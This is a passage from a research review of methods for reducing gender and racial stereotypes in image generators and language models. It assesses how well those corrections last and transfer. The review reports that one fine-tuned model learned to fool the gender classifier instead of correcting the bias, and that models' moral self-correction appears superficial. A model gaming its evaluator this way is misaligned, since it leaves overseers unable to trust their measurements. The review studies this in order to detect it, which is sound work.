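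The program stores its count outside the model, so if someone deletes the count, the next picture follows the model's old default. The count can also be wrong if the program relies on the model's description of its own picture. DALL·E 3, for example, has described a picture as free of puzzle pieces when it wasn't. Separate software would detect the mistake, but it couldn't make the model draw a woman mover, and if the model never drew one, the program would repeat the request forever.

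Choosing at random is simpler and needs no memory. *FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) picks an attribute at random, using probabilities set by the operator, and adds it to the prompt, as in "gender: female". If each prompt has an even chance of specifying a woman, about 89 percent of batches of ten will contain between three and seven such prompts. This avoids having one instruction push all ten pictures the same way.

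Both methods turn a neutral prompt into counter-stereotype requests, so they work only as well as the model follows those requests. Where its defaults were strongest, Qwen-Image drew the requested counter-stereotype 54 percent of the time. If it followed requests for women movers at the same rate, and the software requested women in half the pictures, only about 27 percent of the movers would be women.

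### Have the defaults changed over time?

A model's defaults can change between versions even if the user's prompt stays the same. Wodziński, Rządeczka and colleagues repeated their 2024 study of autism pictures in 2025 and reported the results in *Visual Stereotypes of Autism Spectrum in Janus-Pro-7B*. They used the same 53 prompts in two rounds, about a year apart for most models and four months apart for Janus-Pro. The table shows the average number of autism stereotypes per picture, out of ten.

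| First round | Second round | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (April 2024) | DALL·E 3 (August 2025) | 2.91 | 3.53 |
| Midjourney 5.1 | Midjourney 7 | 3.72 | 4.15 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.6 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 3.92 | 2.74 |
| SDXL | FLUX.1 Pro | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| Janus-Pro, older version | Janus-Pro, newer version | 3.36 | 3.28 |

The average of the five scores hardly changed, from 3.36 to 3.33. Wodziński and colleagues write that older and newer versions didn't differ significantly, but their results table lists two significant differences. Stable Diffusion improved, with a medium-sized effect. DALL·E 3 got slightly worse, though that result wouldn't be significant after correcting for five tests. SDXL and FLUX come from different companies, so that row doesn't compare two versions of one model. Overall, better image quality didn't bring a general reduction in stereotypes,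 and individual models moved in both directions.

The researchers also retried the prompt that forbids puzzles, and only Janus-Pro followed it properly. Janus-Pro also did best with negated statements among the five models shown earlier from NegT2IBench, so it may really handle negation differently.

A second study also generated images on two dates, but it can't show whether the defaults drifted. For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) generated 1,344 pictures in two rounds only four weeks apart, in March and early April 2025. They pooled the rounds to make sure that their results didn't come from a brief fluctuation, and their article doesn't compare the dates.

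Its results do show how much a default depends on the wording. These are the percentages of women in 64 pictures per model and prompt:

| Color portrait photograph of a... | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion (SDXL) | Midjourney 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 48.4 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| warm person | 45.3 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| competent person | 28.1 | 0 | 42.2 |

The researchers had expected mostly men for "person". They suggest that the high share of women may come from companies' corrections for bias, but that doesn't fit the pattern very well. DALL·E 3, whose developer has documented such corrections, was close to an even split, while SDXL, which has few safeguards, drew the most women. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that the models may also associate the words "color portrait" with women.

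Whatever the cause, someone who checked DALL·E 3 only with "person" would have found an almost perfect gender balance, but adding the word "competent" brought back a majority of men.

### Which proportions should the pictures show?

A permanent instruction needs a target, and researchers disagree about what it should be. Richter and colleagues distinguish three options, using ten pictures of CEOs as an example. Matching real proportions would mean showing one woman, since women run about 10 percent of the largest American companies. Equal shares would mean showing five women, and a deliberate counter-stereotype could mean showing ten.

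Images that match real proportions are accurate, but those proportions partly reflect unequal access to education and jobs, as Sakurai and Sato point out. They also differ between countries, and nobody has statistics for most of the things people ask for. Equal shares need no statistics, which may be why researchers often use them, but by this standard an accurate set of pictures of nurses counts as biased. Deliberate counter-stereotypes might draw attention to discrimination or weaken viewers' associations, but would give a false impression of who does a job today.

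A company can also choose something in between. Sakurai and Sato's method allows for this with a single number, T:

p(z) = r(z)^(1/T) / Σ r(z′)^(1/T)

Here r(z) is a group's real share, p(z) is the chance that the software requests that group, and the sum runs over all the groups. If 10 percent of CEOs are women, T = 1 gives 10 percent women, T = 2 gives 25 percent, and a very large T gives almost 50 percent. No positive T makes women the majority, so the formula can't be used for a deliberate counter-stereotype.

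Richter and colleagues asked 719 Americans what gender mix they wanted in pictures of people. Participants first estimated the share of men or women among CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergarten teachers, thieves and terrorists, with nine unrelated questions mixed in to hide the study's purpose. Each participant then looked at 11 pictures of ten people from one of these groups, ranging from no women to all women, and chose the most appropriate picture.

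On average, people chose gender proportions close to what they believed to be true. Across all six groups, 26 percent matched their own estimate exactly, 14 percent wanted only the more common gender, 12 percent wanted that gender in the minority, and 5 percent wanted equal numbers. Men and women answered similarly, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes. Sim and colleagues likewise found little demand for mostly counter-stereotypic pictures.

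Participants' preferences differed between jobs in ways the averages don't show. They thought about 80 percent of CEOs were men but considered about 66 percent appropriate, and about 64 percent of participants chose a smaller share of men than they believed was real. For firefighters, only 28 percent chose a smaller share, and 37 percent chose a larger one. People seem to accept some correction where they see a problem, even if few want full equality.

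The participants were also matching their beliefs about the world, which can be wrong. They estimated that 20 percent of CEOs were women, twice the figure for the largest companies. Three women among ten CEOs would be about right for these participants, though it would be above the share in official statistics and below an equal share.

Richter and colleagues stress that preferences don't settle what is ethical. They think companies may depart from what users expect, but should say openly which values they are following. Companies have been rather vague about those values. In 2022, OpenAI wanted DALL·E 2 to reflect "the diversity of the world's population", which would mean showing women as about half of all firefighters. A year later, OpenAI wrote that its choices for DALL·E 3 might not match the makeup of any particular culture or region. Google said only that users may want "a range of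 people".

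## Does changing the model's weights correct stereotypes more durably?

Changing an image model's weights can correct a stereotype without any instruction in the prompt, so the correction applies to anyone who asks the model for a picture of a CEO. But the correction weakens as prompts differ more from those in the training set, and it rarely extends to other attributes. Research on removing concepts from image models suggests that further training may undo the correction, though none of the debiasing studies below tested this.

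Most of this work uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1, which anyone can download and modify. Users of a closed model such as GPT Image 2 can't change its weights, so only its developer could apply these methods.

### Learned prompts

A soft prompt is a short series of vectors that software puts in front of the vectors for the user's words. Its vectors don't have to match any real words, so a training program can adjust them gradually while the model's weights stay fixed.

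Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *De-Stereotyping Text-to-Image Models Through Prompt Tuning*, trained a soft prompt to balance the people in the pictures. They report that it also works on new prompts. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, object that this result comes from training on one occupation and testing on two others.

Shen and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence. They trained a prefix of five vectors on 1,000 occupations and tested it on 50 new ones. Their bias score is the difference between the shares of men and women in the images for each prompt, so 0 means an even split and 1 means all the people are the same gender. The average score fell from 0.67 to 0.24.

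A soft prompt, like a company's standing instruction, works only while software keeps adding it to users' prompts. It can also reduce image quality. *FairQueue* (2024) traced this problem to learned prompts that disturbed the early denoising steps.

### Fine-tuning toward a target mix

Shen and colleagues also trained the model itself, in this case Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each round of training works as follows:

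1. The model draws 24 pictures for one occupation.
2. A classifier estimates how likely each face is to be a man's or a woman's.
3. The program considers how a series of coin flips could assign a gender to every picture. For each outcome, it finds the assignment that changes the faces least.
4. If a face gets the same gender in at least 80 percent of outcomes, that becomes its target. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, grows as the face gets further from its target.
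5. The loss also includes penalties for unrealistic faces and for changes to the rest of the picture.
6. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

Suppose a batch of ten pictures shows nine men and one woman. The target is "woman" for the woman and for the three men classified with the least confidence, and "man" for four of the other men. The remaining two men have no target because they fall below the 80 percent threshold.

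The main version changes only the text encoder, using LoRA, which trains a small set of extra numbers and adds them to the existing weights. Training for 10,000 rounds took about 48 hours on eight high-end graphics processors and lowered the bias score for new occupations from 0.67 to 0.23. With 60 pictures per prompt, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 by chance.

Training the denoising network instead gave 0.22, and training both parts gave 0.17. But these lower scores overstated the improvement. The lead author found faces that the classifier counted as one gender but that looked like the other, so the model had partly learned to change the classifier's output rather than correct the bias. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend changing the prompt or the text encoder.

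### Editing the attention weights

A faster approach calculates the new weights directly. In the attention layers, one matrix produces each word's key, and another produces its value, the information that the word contributes to the picture. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, change these matrices so that "a developer" produces nearly the same keys and values as "a female developer". Their method, TIME, finds the matrix W′ that minimizes

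Σ ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The solution is

W′ = (λW + Σ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

- W is the original key or value matrix.
- cᵢ is the vector of word i in the neutral prompt.
- vᵢ* is what W produces for the same word in the more specific prompt, where the word's vector also reflects "female".
- λ controls how closely the new matrix stays to the old one.
- I is the identity matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

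For a single word whose vector c has length 1, this simplifies to

W′ = W + (v* − Wc)cᵀ / (1 + λ)

Suppose "developer" has a masculine lean of 0.8 in the original model, and the same word in "female developer" has a lean of −0.8. If λ is 1, the edit moves "developer" halfway, to 0. It also moves other words, but only those whose vectors overlap with that of "developer". If "CEO" has a lean of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.5, it moves half as far as "developer", to 0.5.

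Orgad and colleagues saw this spillover when editing the model to show more women as software developers also produced more female CEOs. They edited 35 professions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, choosing λ separately for each. On new prompts such as "A CEO laughing", the average bias, measured on the same scale as Shen and colleagues' score, fell from 0.57 to 0.28. Editing all the professions together reduced it only to 0.48.

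Even the separate edits often failed to produce an even split. The share of women rose from 4 to 35 percent for CEOs but fell from 85 to 35 percent for teachers. Edits worked best where the original model could already draw the attribute on request (a correlation of 0.73). An edit copies the model's response to such a request, so it would have trouble where the request fails, as when Qwen-Image is asked for a woman mover.

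*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method intended to control the spillover. It replaces the general penalty on changing the weights W with a list of concepts whose keys and values should stay the same. The method repeatedly generates test pictures, counts the men and women in them, and shifts each profession in proportion to its imbalance. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the target, it joins the list. The average bias across 35 professions fell from 0.67 to 0.22, compared with 0.44 for TIME in the same test.

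### Newer encoders and adapters

*LightFair* (2025) also trains the text encoder, but doesn't need a classifier to label each new picture. It moves the vector for "CEO" until the vector is equally far from the average picture of a male CEO and the average picture of a female one. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this cut gender bias from 0.73 to 0.30 and racial bias from 0.54 to 0.18.

LightFair uses the original encoder for the first quarter of the denoising steps and the corrected one after that. Switching earlier sometimes added irrelevant objects to the picture, while switching much later left the bias almost unchanged. So in this model, at least, the gender of the person depicted can still be changed after the first quarter of the process, but not near the end.

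*FairGen* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each gender or racial group. For every picture, software picks one adapter at random, in proportion to the target mix, and adds it to the model's weights. The distance between the actual gender mix and the target fell from 0.424 to 0.003, which corresponds to a change from about 80 percent men to almost exactly half. For race, the distance fell from 0.384 to 0.095.

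The gender score of 0.003 is weaker evidence of balance than it appears. With 100 pictures per occupation, random selection alone would give a typical occupation a score of about 0.06. The lower score suggests that the calculation pooled all the occupations, which would let extra men in one job cancel out extra women in another. The experiments also used neutral prompts, so they don't show what happens when a user asks for a woman and the software picks the male adapter.

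Another method called *FairGen* (2025) steers the denoising process without changing the image model's weights. The similarly named *FairNet* (2025) turns on adapters only for certain inputs, but it appears to be a method for classifiers, and its scores measure accuracy rather than the images a generator produces.

Other researchers have also moved away from retraining. In *FairImagen*, Fu and Brown (2025) change the prompt's vectors after encoding, with a "moderate" loss of image quality and fidelity to the prompt. Three of the researchers who developed the 2023 soft prompt now prefer to steer the random starting noise toward regions that produce minority groups (*Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, 2025). These corrections last only as long as the software keeps applying them.

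### Prompts outside the training set

Shen and colleagues trained the model on prompts in a fixed format, "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person", which few users would type, so they also tested it on 40 freer prompts, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting." LightFair reports a similar test with 30 prompts. The table shows bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after each correction. Shen and colleagues' figures are for a version trained to reduce gender and race bias together.

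| Correction | Usual format | Freer prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, gender | 0.67 → 0.16 | 0.60 → 0.32 |
| Shen and colleagues, race | 0.42 → 0.09 | 0.39 → 0.30 |
| *LightFair*, gender | 0.73 → 0.30 | 0.61 → 0.48 |

Both corrections carry over to freer prompts, but they lose much of their effect. For race, Shen and colleagues' training removed 79 percent of the bias with prompts in the usual format but only 23 percent with the freer ones.

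Unified Concept Editing seems to transfer even less well. Gandikota and colleagues tested it on the professions they had edited. When Shen and colleagues applied the edits and tested 50 other occupations, gender bias fell only from 0.67 to 0.59. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the share of men fell from about 80 to 70 percent. *LightFair* reports no improvement in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the score went from 0.85 to 0.90. All three retests come from researchers promoting rival methods, who had little reason to tune this one carefully. Still, the edit did much less in all three than in its original test.

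The hardest test comes from the automated prompt search by Plitsis and colleagues, which looks for neutral-sounding prompts that skew the pictures. They ran it on two debiased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. One was Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned model, and the other used DiffLens, which corrects the network's activity during generation. These are the percentages of men:

| Source of the prompts | Fine-tuned model | DiffLens |
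|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' test format | 49 | 31 |
| A language model asked for neutral prompts | 59 | 44 |
| A language model asked to favor men subtly | 73 | 46 |
| Automated search for male-biased prompts | 76 | 67 |

A search for bad cases can't show how often users would run into them. The second row is more worrying for everyday use because the fine-tuned model's even gender split became a male majority with prompts that nobody designed to bring out a bias. The shift in race was larger. The fine-tuned model drew white people in 28 percent of pictures with the test format and in 48 percent with the language model's neutral prompts. The automated search raised the share only to 40 percent.

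The search also failed to produce a female majority in the fine-tuned model. The prompts it found for women produced 42 percent women, up from 36 percent with the neutral prompts. Some of the prompts it finds aren't very neutral. Among the examples Plitsis and colleagues print for the original model, one mentions a doctor's commitment to "her patient's well-being" and another puts an engineer in a red dress. They removed prompts that revealed gender before calculating the percentages, but they did this partly with a language model, which could have missed some.

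### Attributes that nobody targeted

Correcting bias in one attribute doesn't automatically correct it in another. When Shen and colleagues trained only on gender, racial bias stayed about the same (0.42 to 0.44). When they trained only on race, gender bias rose from 0.67 to 0.74.

Training on gender and race together reduced both biases, but the share of people classified as old fell from 20 to 15 percent. Shen and colleagues then set a 25 percent target for that share and reached 24.8 percent while keeping the improvements in gender and race. The method can therefore handle several attributes if they are included in training.

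Correcting one attribute can also skew another. Gandikota and colleagues found that 48 percent of the images generated from prompts for "a black person" showed men, compared with 96 percent for "a native american person". A company that balanced race by adding more Native Americans could therefore also add more men.

These results also say little about residual stereotypes, because Shen and colleagues' classifier examines only the largest face in each picture.

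### Costs to other pictures

To look for side effects, Shen and colleagues compared pictures from the original and corrected models for 19 prompts that real users had written. Most pairs looked similar, but some faces had unnatural skin and some cartoons were noisier. The corrected model seemed worse at drawing Snoop Dogg, though it could still draw the actress Elizabeth Olsen. These are the lead author's impressions of a small sample. When the team trained the model on four kinds of prompt at once, faces seemed more likely to blend male and female features.

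Explicit requests for a gender mostly still work after an edit to the model's weights. When Orgad and colleagues edited a model to associate professions more with men, prompts for "a female [profession]" still produced women 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent before. After edits toward women, requests for men succeeded 88 percent of the time, down from 94 percent.

Editing harmed related concepts more. In a separate test of TIME with edits such as turning dogs green, the software classified 90 percent of pictures of related things, such as cats, as correct before the edit and 68 percent after it. General image quality barely changed.

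The damage from edits can also accumulate. Gandikota and colleagues erased artists' styles from a model and found little general damage after 100 erasures, but after 500 the pictures matched their prompts much less well. Debiasing may do less damage than erasing, but a company that wanted to edit every association in IMPLICIT-Bench would need more than 1,800 edits.

### Further training

People often fine-tune open models on their own pictures, for example so the model can draw a particular product or imitate a drawing style. A stereotype correction in the weights would have to survive this fine-tuning to be durable in practice. The closest evidence comes from concept erasure, which tries to stop a model from drawing something, such as an object or an artist's style.

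Erased concepts often return. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning can bring them back, even when the training images are unrelated to them. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) found that concepts erased with Unified Concept Editing and another method reappeared in high quality after light fine-tuning. It concludes that this kind of suppression "often affects only surface behavior".

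An erased concept can also return without further training. In an example from *Erasing with Precision* (2025), a model that was supposed to have lost Van Gogh's style still used it for a painting of a starry night. According to *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), developers of erasure methods still pay limited attention to whether erasure lasts through later fine-tuning.

Unified Concept Editing uses the same equation to erase a concept and to balance a profession, so its bias corrections could be as fragile as its erasures. But erasure tries to remove the model's ability to draw something, while debiasing changes how often the model draws one thing rather than another and leaves it able to draw both. Further training on pictures in which most CEOs are men would probably bring the old default back, whereas training on landscapes might not affect the correction.

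Adapters may have an advantage here because their owner can reattach them after the model changes. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and report almost the same gender balance when they attached them to versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0. This is surprising because the 1.x versions use a different text encoder, and the experiment is worth repeating. The correction still doesn't survive by itself, since someone has to remember to reattach the adapters.

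## How can a lasting correction be told from surface compliance?

A lasting correction continues after the instruction ends and extends to cases the instruction didn't mention, while surface compliance improves only the requested output or the score. The two look the same while the instruction is in effect, so telling them apart requires measuring again later, testing new kinds of prompt, and comparing the results with something known to be fake.

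### Retention in the human data

Retention is the later effect divided by the immediate effect. In the 2016 follow-up by Lai and colleagues, the story about the Black rescuer had an immediate effect of d = 0.52 and an effect of 0.07 a few days later, so its retention was 0.07 / 0.52, or about 13 percent. For the sham intervention, which taught students to fake the test, retention was 0.03 / 1.03, or about 3 percent.

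| Intervention | d at once | d later | Retention | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue story | 0.52 | 0.07 | 13% | −10% to 35% |
| Faking the test (sham) | 1.03 | 0.03 | 3% | −9% to 15% |
| Conditioning with a go/no-go task | 0.26 | 0.09 | 35% | −12% to 81% |
| Conditioning | 0.15 | 0.01 | 7% | −73% to 87% |

Each range is the 95 percent interval for the later effect divided by the immediate effect. This calculation ignores the uncertainty in the immediate effect, so the real ranges are somewhat wider.

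The sham moved the measure most, so a large immediate effect isn't evidence of a correction.

Low retention doesn't prove that the immediate change was fake. The story may have changed what came to people's minds for an hour or so, even though its range overlaps with the sham's. Retention is also unreliable when the immediate effect is small. For example, the go/no-go task has the highest estimated retention of the nine interventions, but its true retention could be almost anything.

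A wide spread of scores can also be a sign of faking. In the larger 2016 study, the standard deviation right after the intervention was 0.74 among the fakers, compared with 0.40 in the control group and at most 0.45 for any real intervention. Some students probably followed the faking instructions closely while others hardly did.

### Transfer in IMPLICIT-Bench

An instruction in a single prompt has zero retention. For a change to the weights, a tester could measure the effect right after the change and again after some unrelated training. Suppose an edit lowers a bias score from 0.67 to 0.23, and the score rises to 0.45 after someone fine-tunes the model on landscapes. Retention would be (0.67 − 0.45) / (0.67 − 0.23), or 50 percent.

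Transfer can be calculated in a similar way, as the effect on cases the intervention didn't target divided by the effect on those it did. Dai and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their prompt-rewriting results allow a rough version. Ratings run from 0 to 5, with higher ratings meaning a more stereotypical picture.

| Stereotype named to the rewriter | Average rating | Reduction | Pictures that still match the prompt |
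|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 3.39 | | 87.5% |
| The prompt's own | 2.60 | 0.79 | 80.4% |
| Another prompt's | 2.97 | 0.42 | 73.9% |
| None | 3.01 | 0.38 | 76.4% |

Naming another prompt's stereotype gave a reduction of 0.42, which is 53 percent of the 0.79 from naming the right one. Rewriting with no stereotype at all did almost as well. Compared with that baseline, the right stereotype added 0.41 and the wrong one only 0.04, so about 10 percent of the benefit from the stereotype information transferred. This is low considering that the wrong stereotype concerned the same subject for 45 percent of the prompts.

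The other 0.38 seems to come from rewriting in general, and part of it may come from pictures that drifted away from the prompt. Such drift can make transfer figures misleading. Embedding steering with long descriptions lowered the average rating to 1.01 with the right stereotype and 1.68 with one from another prompt, which works out to 72 percent transfer, but fewer than a quarter of those pictures still matched the prompt. A fair calculation of transfer would use only matching pictures.

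### A set of tests

The table lists seven tests for a correction to an image model. Each needs many pictures per prompt.

| Test | A lasting correction | Surface compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction | The new mix of people stays | The old default returns |
| Reword the instruction or the request | Results stay about the same | The improvement depends on a particular phrase |
| Change the scene, group or language | Stereotypes that nobody named also weaken | Only the named or trained cases improve |
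| Score details nobody asked about | Roles, clothes and settings also stop following the stereotype | A woman appears, but she watches men carry the boxes |
| Put two people in one scene | Each role goes to men and women about equally often | The man gets the stereotypically male job |
| Ask for scenes where history fixes the answer | The picture matches the record | The picture is diverse anyway |
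| Compare with a sham that only satisfies the classifier | People see a change that the sham lacks | The sham and the correction look equally good |

No intervention in this literature has gone through all seven tests. Fine-tuning passes the first but loses much of its effect when users phrase their prompts more freely. A company's standing instruction fails the first test by design. That may not matter to the company's users, who never see the product without the instruction, but it matters to anyone who uses the same model elsewhere.

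Of these tests, image researchers most often leave out the sham. They could build one by taking the model's ordinary pictures of male CEOs and adding a pattern too faint for people to notice, adjusted until the classifier labels half of the pictures as women. The bias score would then be perfect, though viewers would see the same men as before. If a real correction scores no better than the sham, the score can't show that the correction worked, and people or an unrelated classifier have to judge the pictures.

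Something close to this happened by accident when one of the fine-tuned models described earlier produced faces that the classifier labeled as one gender but that looked like the other.

### Two people in one picture

An image model can seem gender-balanced when it draws one person at a time but still assign jobs by gender stereotype when it draws two. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) tested DALL·E 3 for this with prompts such as "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right". They paired each of 20 occupations stereotyped as male with each of 20 stereotyped as female, in both left-right orders, for a total of 800 prompts. For comparison, they also asked for three pictures of each occupation alone.

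Their stereotype score is the percentage of people who match the stereotype minus the percentage who contradict it. Zero means no overall lean, and 100 means everyone matches. The middle columns below show the scores as shares of women and men.

| Request | Women in female-stereotyped jobs | Men in male-stereotyped jobs | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 75% | 35% | 10.00 |
| Two people | 73% | 75% | 47.38 |
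| Two people, with feedback from a critic model | 53% | 49% | 2.00 |

When images showed one person, those in both male-stereotyped and female-stereotyped jobs were mostly women. When images showed two people, the share of men more than doubled in the male-stereotyped jobs but hardly changed in the female-stereotyped ones.

Counting men and women would have missed this, because about 49 percent of the people in the two-person pictures were women. DALL·E 3 may tend to draw one man and one woman when a prompt mentions two people. If so, the two-person test measures how it assigns the jobs between them, which pictures of one person can't show.

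Wan and Chang also added a fairness instruction, "if all individuals can be a CEO or an assistant irrespective of their gender". For the ten most stereotyped occupations, the score fell from 92 to 26. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers picked the occupations with the most extreme scores.

They also tested pairs of roles from the same field with different amounts of power, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. The instruction moved the score for these pairs from 18.98 to −11.12, which they describe as overshooting. But the new score is closer to zero than the old one, and if this test used 216 pictures, as the original one did, chance alone could easily produce a score 13 points from zero. The result is therefore weak evidence of a new bias in the opposite direction.

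The critic in the last row of the table is GPT-4 with vision. It checks several sample pictures for bias and writes guidelines for the next attempt. This process nearly removed the bias in occupations, and human annotators did most of the classification, so the result doesn't depend on the critic's own assessments. But the improvement still depends on running the critic, and DALL·E 3 is now an old model.

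### Scenes where the facts are fixed

Some requests leave no room for diversity. The men who signed the American Declaration of Independence were white, so a picture that varies their race is wrong. A model that had stopped relying on stereotypes would vary people when the prompt leaves their characteristics open and follow the historical record when it doesn't, whereas a model that merely follows a diversity instruction would vary them in both cases.

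Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, built 756 cases to measure this, each naming a historical event and a group of participants. They used GPT-4o with Wikipedia to label which races or genders took part. Two volunteers checked a sample and found about 93 percent of the labels correct.

Software then classified the faces in each picture into seven racial groups. Accuracy is the share of those groups that the picture correctly includes or correctly leaves out. If everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, it is right about five groups out of seven, or 71 percent. These are DALL·E 3's results for race:

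| Prompt | Accuracy | Racial groups beyond the true number |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "From diverse racial groups" | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Anyone can take part "irrespective of" skin color or race | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The two instructions, with retrieved facts | 68.6% and 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both instructions made the pictures about eight points less accurate. Accuracy wasn't high to begin with, possibly because OpenAI's prompt rewriting was already diversifying the people in the pictures.

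The software added facts by searching Wikipedia and having a language model write what it found into the prompt, which more than reversed the loss. Just asking the language model to think step by step recovered most of the loss, with accuracies of 64.8 and 62.9 percent. Wan and colleagues dismiss this simpler method as limited, which seems unfair in the case of race.

The gender results are harder to trust because, for one instruction, the published table lists identical values for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.

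These cases also can't show on their own that a correction works, because a model that ignored every diversity instruction would do well on them. Testers need to run them alongside open requests, such as one for a firefighter. A good correction would change how the model depicts firefighters without changing how it depicts the signers.

### Direct and indirect tests of language models

Language models show most clearly that a system can pass one kind of bias test and fail another. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 a standard test in which the right answer to an ambiguous question is that there isn't enough information. GPT-4 gave that answer 98 percent of the time.

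They then gave eight models a task based on the IAT. The prompt lists words in random order, half of them about family and half about work, for example, and asks the model to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The bias score is

(share of Julia's words that are about family) + (share of Ben's words that are about work) − 1

If five of Julia's seven words are about family and five of Ben's seven are about work, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means all of Julia's words are about family and all of Ben's are about work. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found a significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black".

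The models' choices showed a similar pattern. When GPT-4 had to assign Julia and Ben to lead workshops on weddings and management, it tended to give Ben the management workshop. Higher scores on the word task were associated with more biased decisions, but the researchers measured this by putting both tasks in the same prompt, so the first answer may have influenced the second.

GPT-4 was less biased when it had to assess only one person and answer yes or no. Wan and Chang found a similar pattern in images, where bias appeared once DALL·E 3 had to divide two roles between two people. Comparing people directly seems to bring out stereotypes in both language and image models.

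The GPT-4 and Claude 3 models in that study are old, and newer ones can reason before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word task for 15 stereotypes with and without reasoning.

| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
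| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the score by more than two thirds in Claude, but made no significant difference in Gemini or Llama. The two GPT scores come from different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them.

A second experiment used neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative words. "Cause", for example, often comes before words like "damage". Reasoning didn't reduce these associations, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. The models that improved may detect a question about a social stereotype and adjust their answers. If so, the association is still there when reasoning is off. That would be closer to surface compliance than to a lasting correction, although a user who always has reasoning on would get the benefit every time.

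### Is self-correction in language models superficial?

A general instruction such as "please don't rely on stereotypes" can work well on language models. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human feedback could avoid harmful outputs when told to, once they reached about 22 billion parameters. They saw this as cause for cautious optimism.

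In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) later studied what such instructions change inside Mistral 7B, a small open model. They measured how closely the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, resembled a direction associated with toxic or biased statements. Instructions to be less toxic changed this similarity only from about 1.03 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 2.

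In a test of gender or stereotype bias, putting the correct answer in the instruction raised accuracy from 63 to 100 percent, but the hidden states still contained much of the bias. An anti-stereotype request to an image model similarly contains the answer. If the request is for a woman working as a mover, a correct picture shows very little about what the model associates with movers.

Liu and colleagues also read the model's rewritten texts. In one, a footballer had called her opponents "a bunch of cowards". Over several rounds of correction, the model kept the insult and added sentences saying that people had condemned it and that she had apologized. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 87 percent of 300 cases and concluded that this kind of self-correction is superficial.

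That example is less damning than it seems because the insult is a quotation in a news report, and deleting it would remove the news. Mistral 7B is also much smaller than the models in which Ganguli and colleagues found the ability, so larger models may behave differently. A small change in similarity could have a large effect on the output. The researchers call their conclusion a hypothesis and ask for more evidence.

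Later work mostly supports the view that moral self-correction is superficial. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that models weren't sensitive to moral differences and made poor use of outside feedback. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) traces the improvement to shortcuts in the wording of the training examples. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) examines why the instructions still help if they change so little inside the model, and presents its results as further evidence for the superficial view.

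### Does "compliance" fit a model?

Surface compliance, as defined here, requires only a pattern of outputs. A model meets the definition if it draws a woman when the prompt is "woman mover" and a man whenever the prompt is just "mover". In people, compliance usually means doing what someone asks while privately thinking otherwise, so the word could be misleading for an image model, which may have no private opinions.

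Bai and colleagues also use "implicit bias" to describe an indirect way of measuring associations, without implying anything about conscious or unconscious states in models or people. They warn against comparing their scores with human IAT scores because their task doesn't involve reaction times.

The term "surface compliance" can wrongly suggest intent. Students who faked the Implicit Association Test (IAT) did so deliberately, but training can produce faces that fool a classifier without anyone intending it, because producing them is an easy way to lower the training loss.

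A neutral prompt is just another input and doesn't reveal what a model is really like, though the word "surface" also suggests that it does. DALL·E 3's even gender split, for example, disappeared when the word "competent" was added to the prompt. A model's "underlying tendency" has to mean what it does across a wide range of prompts, and testers should state that range before they start.

### What internal measurements could add

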